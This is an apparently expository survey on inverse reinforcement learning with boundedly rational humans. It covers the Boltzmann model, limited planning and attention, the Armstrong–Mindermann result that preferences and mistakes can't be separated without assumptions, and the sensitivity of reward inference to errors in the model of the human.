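Ortega and Braun's result gives the Boltzmann formula for a person with a fixed amount of effort to spend. The formula also follows if effort has a price. Suppose the human would choose at random among n options without any thought, and that thinking makes the better options likelier. Let the cost of thinking be proportional to the KL divergence between the human's choices and random choice, at a price of 1/β per unit. The human then picks the probabilities P(a) that maximise

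Σ P(a)·Q(a) − (1/β)·Σ P(a)·ln(n·P(a)).

At the best choice of probabilities, shifting a little probability from one option to another can't bring any gain. This means that

Q(a) − (1/β)·(ln(n·P(a)) + 1)

must be the same for every option. Solving for P(a) gives

P(a) ∝ exp(β·Q(a)),

which is the Boltzmann formula.

In the kitchen, running the dishwasher after a dirty morning is worth 0.8 points more than leaving it off. With β = 0.5, a human who always ran it would gain 0.4 points over choosing at random, but the thinking would use up 1.39 points. Running it 60 percent of the time gains 0.08 points and uses up 0.04 points.

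The Boltzmann formula treats easy and hard decisions the same way. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, give the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to the orange star when the path is easy to find. In another maze, the path to the orange star is just as long but harder to find, and the same person settles for the blue star. The formula can't account for this difference.

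The formula also treats each mistake as independent of the last. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. If not smoking is worth 1 point more to this person, a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 predicts smoking on 27 percent of days. Suppose the machine starts with even odds between this hypothesis and the opposite one, that smoking is worth 1 point more. After 20 straight days of smoking, the odds are about 485 million to one that the person prefers smoking. Random errors average out as the data grow, but an error repeated every day keeps moving the odds in the wrong direction.

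### A cost beyond the horizon

Another constructed example shows how a short planning horizon can mislead the machine. An action gives 1 point now and x points two steps later, where x is −10. The alternative gives 0 points. The human looks only one step ahead, so she does not see x and takes the action.

If the machine assumes that the human planned to the end and made no mistake, it infers that 1 + x ≥ 0, so x is at least −1. If it knows the human's horizon, it infers nothing about x, because the human would have taken the action whatever x was.

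Suppose both machines started out thinking that every value of x between −10 and 10 was equally likely.

| | Assumes full planning | Knows the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of x | −1 to 10 | −10 to 10 |
| Average value of x | 4.5 | 0 |
| Expected value of the action | 5.5 | 1 |
| Expected gain from asking about x first | 0 | about 2 |

If neither machine can ask, both will take the action for the human, who loses 9 points. Knowing the horizon keeps a machine from believing that it already knows enough, though it doesn't tell the machine what x is. The first machine has no reason to ask, since it would take the action for any value of x that it still considers possible. If it also has an action the human lacks that brings about x directly, it will use that too.

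Allowing for random errors hardly helps. With β = 1, a human who planned to the end would take the action about once in 8,100 times if x were −10, and 73 percent of the time if x were 0. Seeing the action once therefore lowers the odds of x being −10 rather than 0 by a factor of about 5,900.

The human's next move can be much more informative, because after one step x is within the human's planning horizon. If the human then tries hard to escape, a machine that knows the horizon can infer that x is bad, and roughly how bad from how much the human gives up to get away. A machine that assumes full planning has to explain why the human would deliberately enter a situation and then give something up to leave it.

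### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman modelled two kinds of systematic error. The first is to value the future inconsistently. Under the discount factor γ used so far, a reward loses the same share of its value with each step of delay, so a person who prefers one of two future rewards keeps preferring it as both come closer. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward at delay d is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to the person today, so they prefer $100 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

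In the paper's main example, Alice wants to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route there passes a donut shop. Another branch of the same donut chain is closer to where she starts. The following illustration uses invented numbers, with k = 1 per step.

| | Nearer donut shop (worth 4) | Donut shop on the way (worth 4) | Café (worth 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 2 steps away: 1.33 | 3 steps away: 1.00 | 5 steps away: 1.67 |
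| At the door of the shop on the way | | 4.00 | 2 steps away: 3.33 |

Alice sets out for the café but changes her mind on the way and gets a donut. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she doesn't foresee this change. Beth, who is *sophisticated*, has the same preferences but knows she would also change her mind at the donut shop's door, so she takes a longer route of 6 steps that avoids it. Even by this route, the café is worth 1.43 to her at the start, more than the nearer donut shop.

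An optimal planner would not have taken Alice's route, because one who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch and one who wanted the café would have reached it. A machine that models only random errors has to attribute her route to a lot of noise. If it also models naive planners, it can infer more precisely that she prefers the café, but not strongly enough to resist the donut.

The second kind of error is a false belief. Alice may not know that the nearer branch is open. Beth may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. The algorithm computes a joint probability distribution over what the person wants, what they think is true, how strongly they discount future rewards, whether they foresee their own changes of mind, and how noisy their choices are.

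Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's conclusions with human judgments. Fifty participants saw a character choose donuts on two occasions out of three, and 54 percent of them inferred that the character preferred the café. The algorithm gave this preference a probability of 59 percent, while a method that did not model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. But the margin of error on the 54 percent was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

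In another test, groups of 31 and 40 people wrote explanations for routes like Alice's and Beth's without knowing what the character believed. False beliefs and ordinary preferences ranked above temptation in both the people's explanations and the algorithm's. Several explanations fit a single route, so the machine has to keep all of them as possibilities until it has more evidence. The comparison is limited because people's guesses about a character aren't the character's real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard of comparison as a priority.

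### Plans that stop early

Alice's difficulty comes from her preferences at the door, but other people fail because they can't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan, stops after a while, carries out the most promising part and then searches again.

Their simulated planner starts from its present state and examines possible next states one at a time. It picks a state s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/τ), where f(s) is the length of the path so far plus a rough estimate of the distance left, and τ sets how random the search is. The planner stops after a random number of states. The machine runs many of these planners, each with a possible goal, and gives more weight to those whose movements match the human's. It extends a plan only when the human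 has gone past the end of it, which saves much computation.

They tested this in mazes with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems. In one maze, the person uses their only key on the first of two doors to the blue gem and then gets stuck. Someone who planned the whole route would have collected both keys first. The machine still inferred that the person wanted the blue gem, because someone planning only a short way ahead would open the first door to get closer to it.

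In a pilot study, eight people watched ten routes, six of them inefficient or failed, and guessed the goal as each route unfolded. The new method's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann method that had privileged information about the routes. When the person in the maze turned back for a forgotten key, the Boltzmann method kept favouring the wrong gem because it treats backtracking as a fairly likely random error. The new method treated turning back as a sign of a new plan.

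Eight people is a very small sample, and again, the machine can agree with observers and still be wrong. A better test used routes from 5 real people whose goals were known. Three quarters of the way through, the machine's leading guess was right 79 percent of the time with three gems to choose from, and 73 percent of the time in a game with five possible words to spell. The method needs a list of possible goals, and nobody can list everything a person might want.

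Jacob and colleagues also replace random error with limited search, but they estimate how much search each person does. They call this amount the *inference budget*. For a given reward function R, the probability of an action is

P(a | R) = Σ P(b)·P(a | R, search stopped after b steps),

where the sum runs over the possible budgets b. This would take a long time to compute if the machine had to run a separate search for every budget. Many search methods, however, improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. One long search then gives the answers for all the shorter ones as well.

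The gains depend heavily on the test. In mazes with five simulated walkers, whose budgets ranged from 1 to 20 steps, the method predicted 44 percent of moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model. It also recovered the budgets almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of β hardly differed between walkers. But Jacob and colleagues generated the walks with the same kind of search that their method assumes.

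The method predicted 44.2 percent of human chess players' moves, and a rival that varied how much the search relies on its initial estimates of which moves are good predicted 43.8 percent. The estimated budgets made sense, rising with the player's rating and with the time allowed per game. In a game where people describe colours to each other, the method's predictions were also about as good as the Boltzmann model's, and it identified the weakest players as those who didn't think about how a listener might misunderstand them.

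A budget can therefore be a reasonable measure of how much a person thought. The chess study doesn't test whether this measure helps a machine learn what people want, because the machine was given the players' goal of winning from the start.

### Things the human leaves out

People also save effort by planning with a simplified picture of the task. Rane and colleagues describe a woman who prefers the coffee at a bakery to that of a fast-food place. The only way into the bakery's courtyard is through a building, and she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. A machine that assumes she knows it is unlocked infers that she prefers the fast-food coffee.

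This resembles the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts, but the missing item is a fact about how the world works, and it can affect many choices at once. Rane and colleagues therefore have the machine infer two things together, the reward function R and the dynamics T̃ that the person had in mind:

P(R, T̃ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

The test grids contained blocks with passable squares, called notches, which some people don't notice, so they walk around the blocks. In the hardest case, a person who prefers the pink goal misses the notches and goes to the yellow goal on two of the three grids. The usual method confidently inferred a preference for yellow. The joint method inferred a preference for pink, because the person went to pink on the one grid where they could reach it without using a notch. If every route to pink had required a notch, the person's behaviour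 could not have revealed this preference.

In an experiment with 100 participants, 70 percent also inferred pink in this case, and at least 98 percent were right in each of the three easier cases. The instructions had told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. The result shows that people can use inattention as an explanation when somebody suggests it, but a machine would need to think of it first.

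Rane and colleagues also cite a bound on how much value a machine can lose by ignoring the person's picture:

loss ≤ γ·Rmax/(1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃),

where Rmax is the size of the largest reward. The difference is 2 if an action always works in reality and never does in the person's picture, as with an unnoticed notch. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then 180 times Rmax. No two policies can differ by more than 20 times Rmax, so the bound is useful only when the person's picture is nearly right.

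Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model how people decide what to leave out. Their driver picks a set C of objects to pay attention to and then drives as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of picking C is proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C)).

V(C) is what the driver really achieves by driving with that picture, |C| is the number of objects in it, and H(C) is a bias towards or away from certain kinds of objects. Without H, the driver is resource-rational and ignores whatever isn't worth the attention. The bias covers habits that don't depend on what is at stake. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may overlook ice even when it matters.

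Suppose the bias against noticing ice is 10 points per patch. The driver will then notice a patch more than half the time only if noticing it is worth more than 11 points, 10 to overcome the bias and 1 for the attention it takes. In one simulated scene, where hitting a parked car loses 100 points, a driver with this bias crosses the first patch of ice but avoids the second. With a bias of 100 points, the driver crosses both.

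Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a liking for ice could explain such driving. They simulated 100 drives by a driver who tends to overlook ice, then applied an inverse reinforcement learning method to them. The method was given the true rewards and could add a bonus for driving on ice, with a separate bonus for ice between traffic cones. It could also adjust the driver's randomness and discount factor. The best-fitting driver was noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver had used two patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver used the first and mostly avoided the second.

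This rules out only the rewards they tried. If the reward can be any function of the state and action, some reward function will always match how often the driver takes each action in each state. For example, the reward for an action can be the logarithm of its frequency in that state. Under the variant of Boltzmann rationality that also favours randomness, this reward reproduces the frequencies exactly. But it only restates how the driver drives, including on ice, so a machine that adopted it would have a reason to drive on ice even though it had noticed the ice.

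Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover their biases. They did this well for biases about ice and cones, but less well for parked cars. Hitting a car is so bad that even a driver with a bias against noticing cars usually notices them, which leaves little evidence of the bias. The method also worked with a more realistic simulator and scenes from real roads, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving per driver. All the drivers were programs, and the machine was given their goals. Inferring goals and biases together would be harder, and the researchers leave it to future work.

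### Limits that change

People plan further ahead at some moments than at others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) model this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Their method learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate for everything after that. Another network sets each policy's weight based on the current state.

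The data came from 52 people who steered a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 who drove on a simulated motorway. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's next action in situations that were not in its training data.

| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, which plans without a limit | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed depth for everybody | 61% | 65% |
| Several depths, with weights fixed for each episode | 62% | 68% |
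| Several depths, with weights that depend on the state | 65% | 72% |
| Imitation, which learns no reward | 69% | 79% |

Limiting the planning depth improved the predictions, and letting it vary improved them further. The learned rewards changed much less. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, and two training runs of the new method correlated only slightly better with each other, at 0.80 and 0.87. Perhaps the standard method already had the rewards roughly right, or both methods share an error. The study can't determine which, because nobody knows these people's true rewards.

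The estimated planning depths are also less reliable than the predictions. Close to a vehicle, the estimated weights shifted toward shallow planning for pedestrians and toward deep planning for drivers. This contrast may reflect the difference between the tasks, but the size of the shift for drivers was only weakly reproducible between training runs.

People's limits change over longer periods too. Somebody who has just bought a dishwasher may need a few weeks to find out which programme gets the pans clean. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that watches such a person. It considers a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time, and a learner that gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. For each, the paper either proves guarantees for methods of inferring the reward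 or shows that none is possible. A no-regret learner can do nearly anything in the first month, as long as its mistakes become rare enough later. The machine should therefore be slow to draw conclusions from early behaviour, which is difficult if it has to start helping on the first day.

### Whether data can replace the theory

All these models rest on a theory of how people think. The alternative is to learn the regularities in human choices by training a large model on them. A prominent example is Centaur, a language model fine-tuned in 2025 on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments.

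Kim and colleagues' results support this approach for prediction. Plain imitation, with no theory of planning or reward, predicted both groups better than any method that learned a reward. For drivers, even a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did as well as imitation. In chess, however, Jacob and colleagues improved on plain imitation by adding a limited search, which raised the share of human moves their network predicted from 42.1 to 44.2 percent. A theory of how people search can therefore slightly improve even a model trained on millions of moves.

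Prediction isn't enough for value alignment, however. Evans and colleagues point out that a model can predict the smoker's choices very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. A machine that relied on such a model would hand over a cigarette every morning. It has to distinguish actions that express what the person wants from those that come from habit or from limited time, memory or attention, and the training data doesn't label which are which.

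Predicting behavior is also not enough for a machine that notices more than the people in the data did. A model of drivers who overlook ice can predict what they will do on an icy road, but a machine that sees the ice can't use the model to infer whether the drivers would want it to slow down unless the model separates what they wanted from what they noticed.

A trained model could still be useful as one part of a larger model. In the chess study, the network supplied first impressions and judgments of positions, while the search represented the player's limited thinking. This division worked because everybody knew the goal. When the goal is unknown, more than one combination of goal and kind of thinking could fit the same moves, and more moves of the same sort may not show which combination is right.

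## Telling preferences from mistakes

A person's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they plan, and the machine sees only the behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude that the machine can't separate the two if it knows nothing in advance about how the person plans, even with unlimited data and a preference for simple explanations.

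### Four explanations of a quiet Friday

Their argument starts from the *planner*, the procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward function into behaviour. If R is the human's reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then

p(R) = π.

The planner p represents all of the human's skill, bias, forgetfulness and haste. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine knows the human's policy π and the environment perfectly, so it can predict everything the human will do. It must then infer both p and the reward function R from π.

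Suppose a human runs the dishwasher every evening except Friday. Most people would give the first explanation, and the other three follow Armstrong and Mindermann's general method.

| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well but forgets on Fridays | Points for clean mornings, minus points for noise | Run it every evening |
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the human does, 0 for anything else | Run it every evening except Friday |
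| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the human does, 0 for anything else | Run it only on Fridays |
| Fixed habit: does the same whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything |

All four pairs produce exactly the same behaviour, and so do many others. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. So the behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

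Acting cautiously doesn't protect a machine in this position either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible. With two actions worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. If the machine chooses between them by tossing a coin, its expected regret is still 1 when one action is worth 1 and the other −1.

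### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a description of something. Their argument has four steps.

1. A program that prints a fitting pair needs only one more short instruction to print the policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
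2. The perfect, perverse and habitual pairs need only the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "always do this, and set every reward to 0". They are therefore among the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Every pair has a mirror image, in which the rewards have the opposite sign and the planner reverses them before it starts. This takes two minus signs, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.
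4. The true pair is probably more complex than the odd ones, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. The policy doesn't contain this information.

A program that describes someone's behavior as a habit can be nearly as short as one that describes it as "likes clean kitchens but forgets on Fridays." Instead of listing an entry for every situation, it can include the shorter program, compute what such a person would do, and label the result a habit that serves no purpose.

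The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples such as an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true pair would have to specify how much of each offer came from the digits and how much from liking the product. If the conjecture is wrong, the true pair might be as simple as the odd ones, but it still wouldn't be much simpler.

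Even "a few extra instructions" can matter, which weakens the argument. If the machine halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The programming language determines which pair this favors, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the true pair could be the shortest in a contrived language. They argue that any reasonable language can express the extra instructions briefly. This is plausible, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

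### Why more environments don't help

If the machine knows how the human plans, it can watch the human in a second environment to tell apart reward functions that look alike in the first. It loses this advantage if it doesn't know how the human plans, because someone who perfectly minimises the reversed rewards behaves the same in every environment as someone who perfectly maximises the true ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) points out that this remains true even if the machine assumes that people plan in the same way in all similar environments.

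Observing the human in more environments can still rule out some of the odd pairs. A reward for "whatever the human does" may have to change when the environment changes, so a machine that requires one reward function for all environments could reject it. But the machine couldn't reject the most dangerous odd pair, the mirror image of the true pair.

### What the machine could assume

People often agree about what someone wants and what they did by mistake, although the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for a minimal set to give the machine.

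Some assumptions are easy to accept. If the machine assumes that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, it can reject the perverse planner and the pointless habit. But this assumption also fits the perfect planner, which implies that the human wants a dirty kitchen on Saturday mornings. To reject that too, the machine needs an assumption about rewards, for instance that how much the human values a clean kitchen and dislikes noise doesn't depend on the day of the week. The quiet Friday must then be a lapse. If a guest sleeps next to the kitchen every Friday, that conclusion is wrong, and watching more Fridays won't correct it.

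People's assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which answers to a decision puzzle were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who relies on a vision-language model's common sense, as Zandonati and colleagues did in 2025, doesn't have to write the assumptions down but still depends on them.

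A machine can sometimes correct for a person's mistakes if it knows what kind they are, as models of limited planning and attention do. If it assumes the wrong kind, it can misread what the person wants. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A machine that can explain her behaviour only by a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that she can write it again.

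In 2015, Russell proposed using bounded optimality to work out how people plan. If people make the best use of limited computing power, the machine could in principle calculate their planning process. Armstrong and Mindermann expect this to be extremely difficult, because many biases may be efficient only in the environments in which humans evolved, and the calculation would have to treat what evolution selected for as people's own goals.

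Recent studies still make assumptions about either preferences or mistakes to learn about the other. In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues gave their machine the drivers' goals and inferred what the drivers overlooked. In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed that a learner's mistakes become rare over time.

If the machine knows what people want in some tasks, it can learn their planner there and use it in others. This avoids the theorem because the machine doesn't have to infer those rewards from behaviour. However, people must plan the same way in both kinds of task, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption because people have rules of thumb for particular tasks. Somebody must also know the rewards in the first tasks. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, note that researchers would have to infer these from people's behaviour or reports, and that if they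 misjudged people's biases while doing so, they would stay mistaken about what people want.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem either, because an answer is also behaviour. A thoroughly perverse person who hated clean kitchens would say she loved them. So the machine has to assume that people mostly report their wants truthfully. This is probably safer than assuming they act on those wants, since a smoker who can't quit can still say he wants to. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they overlook some of their biases.

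### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn the planner from examples, given one extra assumption. In one version, they gave the machine the rewards for most of the tasks. In the other, they gave it no rewards but had it assume that the human planned nearly optimally.

The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. In the first version, the researchers trained the network on tasks with known rewards. Then they held it fixed and adjusted the rewards in each remaining task until the network reproduced the human's policy. In the second version, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

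The "humans" were programs moving across grids of 14 by 14 squares. Seven squares in each grid had rewards or penalties. One program planned optimally, one was short-sighted, two valued the future inconsistently, and two misjudged how reliably their moves would work. Each also had a noisy version, for a total of twelve programs. The machine was given 8,000 policies from each, and in the first version of the experiment it was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them.

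The table shows how much of the highest possible reward an optimal planner would earn by using the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

| Method | Reward, average of all twelve | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
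| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learns both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicted moves best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem gives reason to expect this failure, and an engineer who checked only the predictions would have chosen this method.

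With either extra assumption, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming a fixed one. Shah and colleagues still call their findings mixed, because a neural network is an imprecise planner. When they replaced it with an exact planner, the reward for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1 percent. They conclude that the harm from the network's imprecision outweighs the benefit of learning the biases.

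The experiment's figures make this conclusion less clear. The exact planner earned only 8.7 percent with the noisy version of the same demonstrator, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9 percent, below both methods that learned successfully. Which approach is better therefore depends on how noisy the demonstrators are. The experiment used only programs as demonstrators, so it can't show how noisy real people are.

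### What a wrong model of the human costs

Any assumptions about how people plan will be partly wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the human model leads to only a small error in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measuring the model's error by the KL divergence between the human's real policy and the assumed one.

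In the worst case, if actions are continuous, a human's policy can be arbitrarily close to the machine's model of it in every situation and still lead the machine to infer badly wrong rewards. The squared error in the reward parameters can exceed half its largest possible value.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a human picks a number between 0 and 1. The machine tries to infer θ, which is near 0 for people who like low numbers and near 1 for people who like high ones. Suppose people who like low numbers also greatly overrate an interval around 1, but the interval is so small that this barely changes their policy. If the machine sees a choice in that interval, it infers that the human likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the error in the human's judgment has to match the observed data exactly.

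The optimistic answer requires a condition called *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. This excludes, for example, somebody who switches from vanilla to chocolate as chocolate gets better, then switches back as it gets better still. If the human and the model both meet the condition,

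expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence is an average over the situations the human really visits.

The bound can be loose even for a Boltzmann-rational human. In a constructed example with two options and β = 1, θ is the difference between the options' values and ranges from −5 to 5. The curve bends at a rate of 0.25 at θ = 0. At θ = 5 the rate is only 0.0066, because the human already picks the better option 99.3 percent of the time and a larger θ would hardly change this. The condition has to hold over the whole range, so c is 0.0066 and 2/c is about 300. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of about 1.7 in θ.

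Some sensible behaviour doesn't meet the condition. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

Their experiments support the optimistic answer. They simulated people who were short-sighted, people who overestimated their control over events and people who were still learning the task. Smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred rewards. Ten real people then played a spacecraft-landing game and often crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The machine had to infer the landing pad's position, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers moved its human model from a near-perfect pilot towards a policy that imitated the ten players. But each experiment had only one unknown number, and the theory assumes that the data can identify the true reward parameters.

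### Errors the machine can tolerate

The results are much worse if the reward function can be anything. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) determine which errors in the machine's model of the human still let it learn a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, given unlimited data. They also ask when the learned reward function ranks all policies correctly.

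A machine that assumes the human acts optimally can't account for any mistakes. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong β and still get the whole ranking right, because a wrong β only multiplies the inferred rewards by a positive number. β mattered a great deal in the kitchen example because the machine had seen only one evening and was choosing between two reward functions of fixed size. A machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality also correctly identifies the best policies for any human who takes every action sometimes and the best actions more often than any others. This covers many people whose mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula, but not somebody who gives in to the same temptation nearly every day.

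None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In the earlier example of a human who pushes an object to B and walks on to the goal, suppose the true discount factor is 0.9 but the machine uses 0.89 to infer the rewards. Rewards of 45.4 for the push and −50 for the walk can then explain the human's choices perfectly, since 45.4 − 0.89 × 50 = 0.9, the plan's true value. If the machine then plans with these rewards and the true factor, it values the plan at only 45.4 − 0.9 × 50 = 0.4. Waiting is worth 0.5, so the machine waits, and the human loses 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points.

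Such a small error in the discount factor matters here because the two rewards are very large and nearly cancel each other out. A machine that considered only rewards between −1 and 1 would still push.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the inferred reward function with a STARC distance, which runs from 0 to 1. They prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible if there is any mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small. At that distance, the true and inferred reward functions have almost nothing in common. If the observed policy contains small errors, no guarantee below 1 is possible for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, including the Boltzmann model.

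This can happen when a person is nearly indifferent. With β = 1, somebody who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 points chooses tea 50.25 percent of the time, and somebody with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Getting the wrong drink loses the person only 0.01 points, but a STARC distance does not account for the size of the stakes. The theorem would be less worrying if people chose almost at random only when little was at stake, but someone who is tired or confused may also do so when a lot is at stake.

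Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, which can be small even when the preferences are opposite, and for leaving open how often log-concavity holds. The criticisms are fair, but Skalse and Abate's own theorems allow reward functions that few people would consider plausible. They suggest that excluding some reward functions may avoid the worst results, provided the true one isn't excluded. Such a restriction is also a normative assumption, so the assumptions that help the machine tell preferences from mistakes could also make it less sensitive to errors in its human model.

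### Mistakes that reveal more than good choices

Human mistakes can also help the machine. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who has to merge into traffic and may or may not care a lot about speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever she preferred. After observing her, the machine was hardly better than chance at picking her reward function from four candidates.

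A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed, and otherwise merges. Watching her typically raised the probability that the machine gave to the true reward function from 25 percent to about 50 percent. Her short-sightedness makes her a worse driver, but it also makes her behaviour depend more on what she wants.

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths in 20 random environments with 64 possible reward functions. Given enough data, seven of the eight kinds were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. Even random errors can help, because they are more common when the options are close in value. A perfectly rational person always picks an option worth 10, whether the alternative is worth 9 or 0, but a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 73 percent of the time when the alternative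 is worth 9 and almost always when it is worth 0.

The machine benefits only if it models the right kind of irrationality. When it treated biased humans as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it ignored their behaviour and kept its original beliefs. In many cases, modelling the right kind of bias was enough to beat the Boltzmann assumption, even with the strength of the bias unknown. The machine also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness than when it treated the errors as random. These results are encouraging for designers who can't model people exactly, though all the humans were simulated.

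### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A human who is teaching also reveals more than one who is just doing the task. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan showed in 2019 that when it is unclear whether a person is teaching, the safer choice is for the machine to assume they aren't.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game illustrates this. A human who wants shape B may put the first block at the side or on top, but one who is teaching always puts it on top. Suppose 20 percent of humans want shape A and the rest want B. The average scores, out of a possible 2, are as follows.

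| | Machine assumes no teaching | Machine assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Human isn't teaching | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human is teaching | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The machine that assumes the human is teaching gets the best score with a teacher. But when an ordinary human who wants B happens to start at the side, that machine infers that the human wants A and spoils the shape. The other machine scores 1.6 in both cases.

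The same ordering holds in any game where the two parties share a reward. Suppose one machine assumes that the human isn't teaching, and responds as well as possible to an ordinary human, who isn't. A teacher chooses her actions to get the best result from this machine, so she does at least as well with it as an ordinary human does. An ordinary human does at least as well with it as with a machine that assumes teaching, because it is already the best partner for her. The machine that assumes no teaching therefore does at least as well with either human as the machine that assumes teaching does with an ordinary one.

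A designer can safely assume by default that people aren't teaching, even though Chan and colleagues found that treating unusual people as ordinary can be disastrous. A teacher departs from ordinary behaviour to help the machine, and she takes into account how it will interpret her. The short-sighted driver, by contrast, overtakes off the road however the machine interprets it, so nothing limits the harm if the machine misinterprets her. Assuming that people's mistakes are random is therefore not a safe default.

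Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task. A machine that didn't model this irrationality could badly misunderstand what they were trying to teach.

### Whether there is a true reward function

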